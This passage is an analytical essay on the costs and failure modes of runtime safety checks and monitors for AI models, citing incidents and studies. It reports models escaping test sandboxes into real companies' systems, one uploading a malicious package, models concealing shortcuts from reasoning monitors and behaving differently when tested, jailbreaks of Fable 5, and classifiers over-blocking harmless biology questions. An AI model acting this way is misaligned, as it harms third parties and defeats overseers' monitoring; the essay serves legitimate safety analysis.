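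Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model score harm from 0 to 10 in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action scoring at least 7 that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

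Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, also attacked the classifier with artificial examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The classifier uses a few extra tokens per action. Since August 2026, Anthropic has not charged customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these tokens.

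### Judging a whole sequence of actions

Auto mode's classifier can read an agent's earlier commands, but it decides only whether to allow the next one. That may not be enough for an agent that works for days. An agent that copies a customer database in the morning and connects to an outside server in the afternoon may be doing two ordinary jobs, or it may be stealing data. OpenAI also found that individual steps by its long-running model could look acceptable even when they led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, and the company suspended access to the model.

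OpenAI then built a monitor that checks the whole sequence as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary. The agent doesn't have to wait at every step. If the monitor finds a problem, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Some harm can happen before the pause, but the monitor doesn't have to detect harm from a single command.

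To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be minor. In one, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. The test is only a rough guide, because the model doesn't always behave the same way when a situation is replayed. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, so the improvement after OpenAI restored access did not come from monitoring alone.

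The cost of judging a sequence depends on how the monitor reads it. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps of 600 tokens each, which makes a record of 60,000 tokens. If the monitor rereads the whole record after every step, it processes

$$600 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 3.03 \text{ million}$$

tokens, about 50 times the length of the record. For a monitor a twentieth the size of the protected model, that is an overhead of about 250%. Rereading every ten steps would reduce it to 27.5%. If the monitor keeps its own KV cache and reads each new token once, the overhead is 5%. These figures leave out attention, which adds a lot to the compute at this length.

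### OpenAI's 20% overhead

In March 2026, OpenAI was reviewing its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the reviewing model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the agents' reasoning and tool use and sent suspicious cases to people. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the model had monitored tens of millions of sessions in five months, raising no alerts at the highest severity level and about 1,000 of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests.

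By August, two developments had made a slow review harder to justify. OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response. Probes now run on every token the model writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute. The investigators check the agent's actions, its reasoning where available, and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

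OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags concerning activity. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after the system flags the activity, long enough to write 180,000 tokens at 50 a second. In the earlier example with 90% of the files backed up, an hour would cause $100 of permanent damage, twice the company's limit. The system is much faster than a weekly review, but it can't replace a check before an irreversible action.

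OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After August 7, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though it varies a lot with the kind of work. Probes use so little compute that nearly all of the overhead must come from the investigators. An investigator as large as the agent, reading the agent's whole record once, would use about as much compute as the agent did. An overhead of 20% would cover one such reading of every fifth record, or ten readings of every fiftieth.

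The 20% applies only to the monitored work. If that were a tenth of a company's inference, total inference compute would rise by 2%, and if it were half, by 10%. OpenAI did not disclose the share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson told The Register that the cost came from internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. Astra was still unreleased at the time, so this leaves open who would pay if the same system monitored customers' agents. OpenAI promised a post with more detail, so for budgeting, the 20% is best treated as an early estimate from August 2026.

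### Searching the records afterwards

A later review can look for problems that nobody was watching for when the model ran. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company running the tests had told the models they had no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and in August it found a fourth among transcripts the search had missed.

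Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage kept the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

The first stage made the search affordable. If the average transcript had 10,000 tokens, having a model read 9.2 million transcripts at $8 per million tokens would cost about $740,000, and reading all 481 million would cost $38 million. Anthropic pays less than list price to run its own models, but the ratio would be the same. The saving depends on knowing what to look for, because the first stage filtered out transcripts with no sign of internet access.

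The fourth incident happened in January, about seven months before Anthropic found it. By then the review could only help the company notify the victims and prevent a repeat. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even an alert delayed by an hour might have stopped some of the harm.

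Anthropic also tested whether its current checks would have caught the three incidents from July. Its new live monitors, which block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three. Offline monitors that read the model's reasoning also caught two, but missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated statements that everything around it was a simulation. Anthropic had built some of these checks with the incidents in mind, so they may do less well on new incidents.

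The company has since moved more of its checks earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. A new classifier now looks for models that try to escape a test environment or that unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

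Outside these evaluations, Anthropic still reviews much of its internal traffic after the fact, and only a sample of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) gives the sampling rates from the company's report.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from common agent programs | Output only | 100% |
| Output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
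| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A further stage removes false alarms, and about 50 cases a week reach human reviewers.

Sampling reduces compute in direct proportion. A monitor that would add 100% if it read everything adds 25% at the highest sampling rate for prompts and outputs, and 0.2% at the rate for other tool use. If a monitor reads a share $s$ of the traffic and has recall $r$, its chance of catching at least one of $n$ independent incidents is

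$$1-(1-sr)^n$$

With a recall of 80%, a monitor that reads 25% of traffic has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten incidents. A monitor that reads 0.2% has a 1.6% chance, and a model would have to misbehave about 430 times for that monitor to have an even chance of catching it at least once. Light sampling can therefore detect repeated misbehavior, but it will almost certainly miss a single disaster. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

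As in any cascade, the stage that removes false alarms also loses some attacks. If the monitor samples 25% of traffic and 63% of the attacks in that sample reach a person, people see only 16% of all attacks. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag artificial attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. It also gives little weight to OpenAI's finding that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported, since employees may notice only the obvious cases. It recommends that companies publish both the share of output they monitor and the share of artificial attacks that reach a person.

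Reviewing outputs after the fact also requires keeping records, which can conflict with customers' privacy. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Some of Anthropic's customers currently have agreements under which it keeps none of their data.

An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, outside the company's logging and monitoring. The agent started other agents, and people noticed when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

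## False alarms and the ways runtime checks fail

Most of the conversations a runtime check flags may be harmless even if the check is accurate, because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and its check has a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the figures Anthropic reported for Claude's self-assessment. The check would flag 78 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 129 would be correct.

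If a share $h$ of conversations is harmful, and the check has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{hr}{hr + (1-h)f}$$

When harm is rare, the share of flags that are correct depends much more on the false-positive rate than on recall. Perfect recall would raise this share only from 0.8% to 1%. Keeping recall at 78% and cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to 44%.

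### What to do with the flags

If the service blocks everything the check flags, it interrupts 128 harmless conversations for each harmful one it stops. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is.

If people review the flags instead and spend three minutes on each, they need about 504 hours, or 63 eight-hour days, to find the 78 harmful conversations. A second check that clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the correct ones would leave about 170 conversations, which reviewers could read in 8.5 hours to find 70 harmful ones. A real second check would probably clear fewer false flags, because a harmless conversation that triggered the first check may trigger the second for the same reason.

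Reviewers can also look only at accounts with several flags, such as three in a day. A harmless user with ten conversations has about a one in 8,800 chance of reaching three flags, while someone who misuses the model in all ten almost certainly will. But these odds hold only if false alarms are spread randomly across users. A virologist who asks about viruses all day will set off the check repeatedly and will look much like an attacker on a list of flagged accounts.

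### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model as Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and as Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of rival AI models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). When a classifier fired in one of Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user. Developers who called the model from their own software got a refusal by default, according to Anthropic.

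Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. One benefit is that a weak jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches only requests inside the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it.

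The classifier blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons. The company's tests indicated that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

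In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions on average had a fallback, but Tech Jacks Solutions points out that this average is of little use to people whose work triggers the classifiers. Suppose 4% of users work in an affected field and hit a fallback in 90% of their sessions, while everyone else hits one in 1% of theirs. If all users have the same number of sessions, the average is 4.6%.

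The complaints fit that pattern. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who found that the word "cancer" set off the biology safeguard. Developers reported fallbacks on routine questions about servers and system configuration. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch the day after the launch, but that Fable 5 answered it normally by the time the article appeared.

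A safety classifier's false-positive rate is hard to measure from outside when its developer can change it quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test that gave Fable 5 harmless exam questions and used Opus 4.8 as a control. It warns that its results are a snapshot, because Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model.

A fallback is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, but it can affect more than one reply. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and Anthropic tells users that the original request may then set off the classifier again. The trigger may be something the user never typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on the newer Opus models also read files, search results and the model's memory of earlier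 conversations. For an agent, one false alarm can ruin a long task. In a test of automated business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened.

Some critics objected to the policy itself, not just its errors. One, quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that concentrating advanced capabilities in a few hands slows scientific progress. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, found that the model performed considerably better than almost every other public model.

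### Retuning the classifiers

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on newly generated data. In August the company reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Users could now get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, but Fable 5 still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers gained little.

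The announcement gives no recall figures for the old or new classifier. It states only that the new one still generally flags harmful requests and research with both good and bad uses. A developer can reduce fallbacks by making a classifier more accurate or more permissive, and the 85% figure does not show which happened.

Most of the remaining fallbacks may still be false alarms. If harmful requests caused 20 of every 10,000 biology fallbacks before the change, and the new classifier flags 1,500 requests, including all 20 harmful ones, only 1.3% of its flags are correct.

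Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the cybersecurity safeguards will intervene about 60% less often in each Claude Code session. Part of the reduction comes from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them, so some requests that the old classifier correctly flagged are now allowed. Elsewhere, the announcement describes the same change as 60% fewer false positives, which may overstate how much the classifier's accuracy improved.

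Better training data cannot remove every false alarm, because security professionals and criminals sometimes make the same request. Anthropic acknowledges that what separates them is who is doing the work and with whose permission. It has therefore set up verification programmes that give security and life-science professionals access to models with more permissive safeguards. Looser safeguards make sense for vetted users because harmful requests should be much rarer among them, so a check with the same false-positive rate would inconvenience more legitimate users for each attacker it stopped.

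### A check that nobody switched on

Safeguards can also fail because a check is not turned on or because the people with access are poorly vetted. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had hired them, many without screening strict enough to stop even a moderately capable attacker.

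A single setting, meant only for internal use, had turned off both the blocking and the logging. The disabled check could not alert anyone that it was off, and there was no log for a later monitor to read, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses. The review could have missed harmful answers to innocent-looking questions, because Sonnet 5 read only the human side of the conversations. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely.

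Whether an attacker can find a gap in coverage matters more than the gap's size. A check that covers 95% of traffic loses 5% of its recall if harmful requests are spread evenly across all traffic. But an attacker who discovers the uncovered 5% can send every harmful request through it, and the check's recall on that attacker's requests falls to zero.

Simple counts can reveal a missing check. The 1,197 high-risk transcripts average about 25 a week over eleven months, so several weeks without a flag from the platform would have been suspicious. Developers can also send a known harmful test request through every route each day and raise an alarm if nothing flags it. Separate switches for blocking and logging would at least preserve the evidence when someone turns off blocking.

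A check can also run without alerting anyone to the problems it should reveal. Anthropic argues in its August risk report that serious misbehaviour would come to light, partly because of automated transcript monitoring. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) replies that the company overlooked its models' unintended internet access during cybersecurity tests, including three break-ins, until events at OpenAI prompted a search.

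### A checker with the same blind spots

If two checks each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, 4% of attacks get past both. If the second check misses half of the attacks that the first one missed, 10% get past both. A model that checks its own work, or the work of a closely related model, is likely to be closer to the second case, as models' leniency towards their own actions suggests.

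Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft of its August risk report, with access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. According to The Next Web, the review opened with a disclosure that the reviewer was a Claude model examining an assessment of Claude models. The review, produced after 24 minutes, rated the report largely faithful but criticised one section as more reassuring than the evidence justified. It also objected to Anthropic's removal of an incident that it rated among the most informative. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. A related checker can therefore find real faults, but it cannot find those that both it and the model being checked would miss.

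Shared errors don't show up in the flags, and random samples rarely uncover them. In the service with a million conversations, the check misses 22 harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include at least one of those only about a fifth of the time. Planting known attacks in the traffic and counting how many each check misses is more efficient, as is combining checks that use different evidence, such as the text, the model's activations and its tool logs.

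### Attackers who learn from each block

Attackers learn from each block that an attempt failed, and a series of blocks can show them roughly what the check allows. If they learn to evade it, the number of flags falls, which the operator could mistake for a sign that they have given up.

Anthropic first tried to avoid this problem by hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards. If a request seemed aimed at building a rival frontier model, Fable 5 would give a subtly worse answer without telling the user. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and others feared that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model. Anthropic reversed the decision a day after the launch and made the fallback visible.

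Anthropic explained, in a statement Willison quotes, that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can have a narrow target and very few false positives. It called its choice to hide the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". In the rest of the statement, reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it warned that visibility would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. Harmless users are therefore flagged more often because attackers can experiment with a visible safeguard.

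Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government put export controls on both forms of the model. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the start of July. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

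Anthropic has since drafted a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The score depends on how much the technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If weaker public models can already do the same thing, the score is zero. With an agreed scale, a developer could leave some low-scoring jailbreaks alone instead of widening the safety margin for each one.

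Closing accounts also slows attackers down, because they lose the account and any trust it had built up. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, almost 7,900 a day. Bans slow attackers less when new accounts are easy to open, and people who distil Claude's abilities use thousands of fake ones. Paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, as Anthropic also does, can help the developer learn from successful attacks that runtime checks don't flag.

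### Training that hides the evidence

Many agent monitors depend on the model writing down what it is doing. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 in which a model ended its tests early to appear to pass them. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers penalised another model during training for bad reasoning, it cheated less but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating.

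Google measured this effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, the penalty for taking shortcuts on tasks reached the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

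If the number of shortcuts had grown in line with the signs of them in the solutions, from 100 to 126, the number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have reported a modest improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, and suggests that keeping the reasoning away from whatever scores the model could prevent the problem. Doing so takes constant care, and according to thezvi, Anthropic has exposed its own models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

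To detect the problem, a developer has to compare the reasoning with something else, such as the finished code or a log of the agent's commands. If the reasoning becomes cleaner but the code does not, the reasoning is now weaker evidence. The developer should then measure the monitor's recall again, because the figure from before training no longer applies.

Monitoring may become harder even without this mistake. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some design changes help models reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable. A test may also be developed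 only after a model's release. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

### Which of these failures training avoids

Training-time alignment avoids some of these problems because it is part of the model and makes no separate decision to block.

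| Failure | What the operator sees | Does safety training avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Complaints, appeals and frequent fallbacks | Partly, since a trained model can also refuse harmless requests |
| A check that is off | No flags, and perhaps no logs | Yes, wherever the developer uses the trained weights |
| Shared blind spots | Nothing, until different evidence disagrees | No, since the model acts on its own blind spots |
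| Attackers who learn from blocks | Repeated attempts, then fewer flags | No, since a refusal also tells them to try again |
| Reasoning that hides misbehaviour | Cleaner reasoning but no better actions | No, since training causes it |

In Anthropic's tests of ordinary safety topics, Fable 5 without its extra classifiers very rarely refused harmless requests, so the complaints about false alarms were about the classifiers and not the model's training. But those tests did not cover using the trained model alone to screen all biology requests. If Anthropic had trained it to refuse anything close to a weapon, harmless users might have met many of the same refusals, and the company could not have adjusted them without changing the model.

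Safety training is also part of the model's weights, so a misplaced setting cannot turn it off. If the checks are not running, it is the only protection left, and it sometimes fails. In the cybersecurity tests that led to the three break-ins, Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August, in which Mythos 5, again without those safeguards, took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, but also to the models' tendency to reason their way to convenient conclusions and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

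Those are faults of training, which also generalises unevenly to new situations. Its effects are hard to measure too, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Mythos 5 often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, and did not always mention this in its reasoning. A developer that judges the model only by its test results may overestimate how safe it is, whereas a check on live traffic examines how the model responds to real requests.

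## How model size and stakes decide what is worth paying for

Whether a check is worth running depends on the model it protects. As that model gets larger, a separate checker of fixed size adds a smaller percentage to its compute, the model becomes better at judging its own conversations, and its failures can do more harm. All three effects favour more checking on large models, and they also change which kind of check is most worthwhile.

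### When a separate checker becomes the cheaper option

If a classifier reads every token that the protected model processes, its overhead is its size divided by the protected model's size. The table uses the running example to compare a 4-billion-parameter classifier with two checks that the protected model runs on itself.

| Protected model | Separate classifier | Self-report | Critique and revision, cache kept |
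|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 50% | 1.5% | 40% |
| 100 billion | 4% | 1.5% | 40% |
| 400 billion | 1% | 1.5% | 40% |

The self-checks add the same percentage of compute at every model size because each token they use takes more compute on a larger model. Self-report therefore needs less compute than the classifier on models with fewer than about 270 billion parameters, and more on larger ones. Critique and revision needs less than the classifier only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

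A probe needs very little compute at any model size. For a model with width $d$ and the usual layout, a probe on all layers uses about $1/(12d)$ of the model's compute per token. That is about 1/49,000 at a width of 4,096 and 1/120,000 at a width of 10,000.

Using the same classifier for a larger model reduces the relative overhead, but only works while that classifier is good enough. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI's 2025 study of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning, found that larger and more capable models generally make better monitors. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* similarly argues that detecting misuse is a capability, and recommends stronger models for subtle cases. If a developer enlarges the classifier along with the protected model, keeping it at a twentieth of the parameters, the overhead stays at 5%.

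### Small models are poor judges of themselves

Small models are bad at self-report. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic tested it on models of four sizes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was about 16% for the smallest model and 96% for the largest. The 96% is well above the 78% reported for Claude Fable 5, so the two tests probably used different conversations or labels. The report gives no parameter counts, so it doesn't show how large a model must be for its verdicts to be useful.

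Low recall also wastes reviewers' time. In a million conversations with 100 harmful ones, the smallest and largest models would each raise 9,999 false alarms, but the smallest would catch 16 harmful conversations and the largest 96. The smallest model uses less compute per verdict, but reviewing its false alarms would take just as long, about 500 hours at three minutes each. That is about 31 hours for each harmful conversation it caught, compared with about 5 for the largest model.

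In 2023, models seemed to need a minimum size for this kind of self-correction. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The researchers asked such questions plainly, then with a request to avoid stereotypes, and then with that request and a step in which the model first wrote about how to avoid them.

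Without a request to avoid bias, larger models gave more biased answers. Models could correct this on request starting at 22 billion parameters, and at 175 billion the request and the written reasoning together reduced the bias score by 84%. This method uses much less compute than critique and revision because the model never writes a draft. In the running example, the 256 tokens the researchers allowed for reasoning would add 13% to the compute, 1 cent to the price and 5 seconds to the wait.

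The largest model could also overcorrect. In a test of admissions to a law school course, it favoured white applicants over Black ones by 3% when asked plainly, but favoured Black applicants by 7% with the request and the reasoning.

Later work found the same ability in much smaller models. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, tested models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters on similar questions. Every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters gave fairer answers when asked to, while a model with 1 billion got worse. The researchers put the threshold at 3.8 billion, but they tested no models between 1 billion and 3.8 billion, and the models came from different families with different training.

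Training may matter more than size here. Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 beat every Llama 2 model, including the 70-billion-parameter one, on one of the two question sets. Liu and colleagues credit its safety training. A developer with a small model may therefore gain more from choosing a better-trained one than from adding a self-check.

A request that named the problem, stereotypes about occupations, helped the smaller models more than a general request did. This fits the finding by Stav and colleagues that revision works well when the model has an explicit constraint to verify. But none of the models consistently resisted instructions to give biased answers, so a self-check that depends on following instructions can fail if an attacker controls the instructions.

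Some apparent gains in small models come from fixing an answer's format, not from better judgement. A first answer that the grading program cannot read counts as wrong, so a revision that only fixes the format looks like a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates this effect from real changes by comparing cases in which the program could read both answers. In small and medium-sized models, the real change was small and steady, and nearly all of the variation in results came from formatting. A developer who tests a self-check on a small model should therefore count readable answers separately.

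Running the check more often is unlikely to make up for a weak judge. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that performance levels off over repeated rounds, while each round takes about as much compute and time as the last.

### The harm a failure can do

Zhang and colleagues argue that monitoring has to keep pace with capability because better coding, reasoning and autonomy make each new model more useful to malicious actors. Anthropic has followed this logic with its own models. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company first applied its stricter safeguards against catastrophic misuse to Claude Opus 4, because its previous best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them. When Claude Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessor, Anthropic kept it from general release and gave it only to selected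 partners for defensive security work.

A small model can still do serious harm if it can act. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could copy themselves onto cheap devices such as TV boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware. Zhou and Freeman expect that by the end of 2026, small models will match larger ones that can complete the whole process in simplified tests.

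Good training can make failures rarer even as each one becomes more serious. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, tested models on 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gave forbidden help 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. If one in 10,000 requests to a live service asked for such help, the open-weight model would give about 44 harmful answers per million requests, and each of the best two closed models would give fewer than one. Leaving either of those two unchecked would be more dangerous than leaving the open-weight model unchecked only if each of its failures did more than 44 times as much harm.

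### A smaller model that reasons for longer

Developers can also choose a model that is easier to check. In its 2025 study, OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied about 100-fold, gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning, and ran them with different amounts of reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and monitors could detect more from its reasoning. One likely cause is that a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

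OpenAI calls the extra compute this choice requires a monitorability tax. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model handles the running example with 500 tokens of reasoning, and a 25-billion-parameter model needs 10,000 tokens to do as well. The larger model uses 500 trillion operations and the smaller one uses 600 trillion, or 20% more. Adding a separate 5-billion-parameter monitor raises the difference to 37%, because the monitor has to read the smaller model's longer reasoning.

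The delay is a bigger problem. By the square-root rule, the smaller model writes about twice as fast, but the user still waits 100 seconds for the first word instead of 10. OpenAI did not consider waiting time in its comparison. It also trained each model only once and measured ability on maths, science and coding, the subjects the models had trained on, so the trade-off may be different for other tasks. The delay would matter less for an agent that works overnight than for a chatbot.

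Another OpenAI study supports choosing a smaller model. It measured how well models could control their written reasoning in ways that would make them harder to monitor. Larger models had more control, and all the models had less when they reasoned for longer.

Asking a follow-up question may achieve some of the same benefit for less compute. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" after they had answered, and gave the monitor the reasoning that followed. This helped most when the model had reasoned little the first time. It helped less when the monitor saw only the reply, because the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. If the question and the new reasoning take 350 tokens, they add 17.5% to one exchange in the running example, or 0.35% on average if the developer asks about 2% of exchanges.

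Companies that rent a model often can't use these methods. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning, and that some Claude models omit the reasoning by default. OpenAI publishes monitorability results in the system cards for its reasoning models, so customers can at least compare models before choosing one.

### The decision rule

The break-even calculation for training compared two ways of preventing the same harm. Once the model is trained, the developer has to decide whether a check is worth buying for the harm that remains. It is worth buying if

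$$h\,r\,H > c + f\,F$$

where $h$ is the share of requests that still end in harm after training, $r$ is the share of that harm the check stops, and $H$ is the average loss per harmful case. On the other side, $c$ is the check's cost per request, $f$ is its false-positive rate and $F$ is the cost of one false alarm.

Suppose one request in a million still ends in harm. A probe-led check costs $0.0002 per request, stops 80% of the harm, and wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests at a cost of $1 each. The table compares it with critique and revision alone, which costs $0.03 per request and is assumed to have the same recall and false-positive rate.

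| Check | Loss per harmful case | Loss prevented per million requests | Cost per million requests | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe-led check | $1,000 | $800 | $700 | Yes |
| Critique and revision alone | $1,000 | $800 | $30,500 | No |
| Critique and revision alone | $100,000 | $80,000 | $30,500 | Yes |
| Critique and revision added to the probe-led check | $100,000 | $10,000 | At least $30,000 | No |

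In the last row, critique and revision raises recall from 80% to 90%, so the developer should count only the extra 10 percentage points as its benefit. It is worth adding only if it prevents losses of more than $300,000 per case.

The loop becomes worth adding at $100,000 per case if it runs only on the 5.5% of requests that the probe scores as most suspicious, which lowers its cost to $1,650 per million requests. This holds only if the additional harmful cases are among that 5.5%.

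At $1,000 per case, the probe-led check would exactly break even if it cost 0.03 cents per request, the figure calculated earlier for Anthropic's probe-led classifiers.

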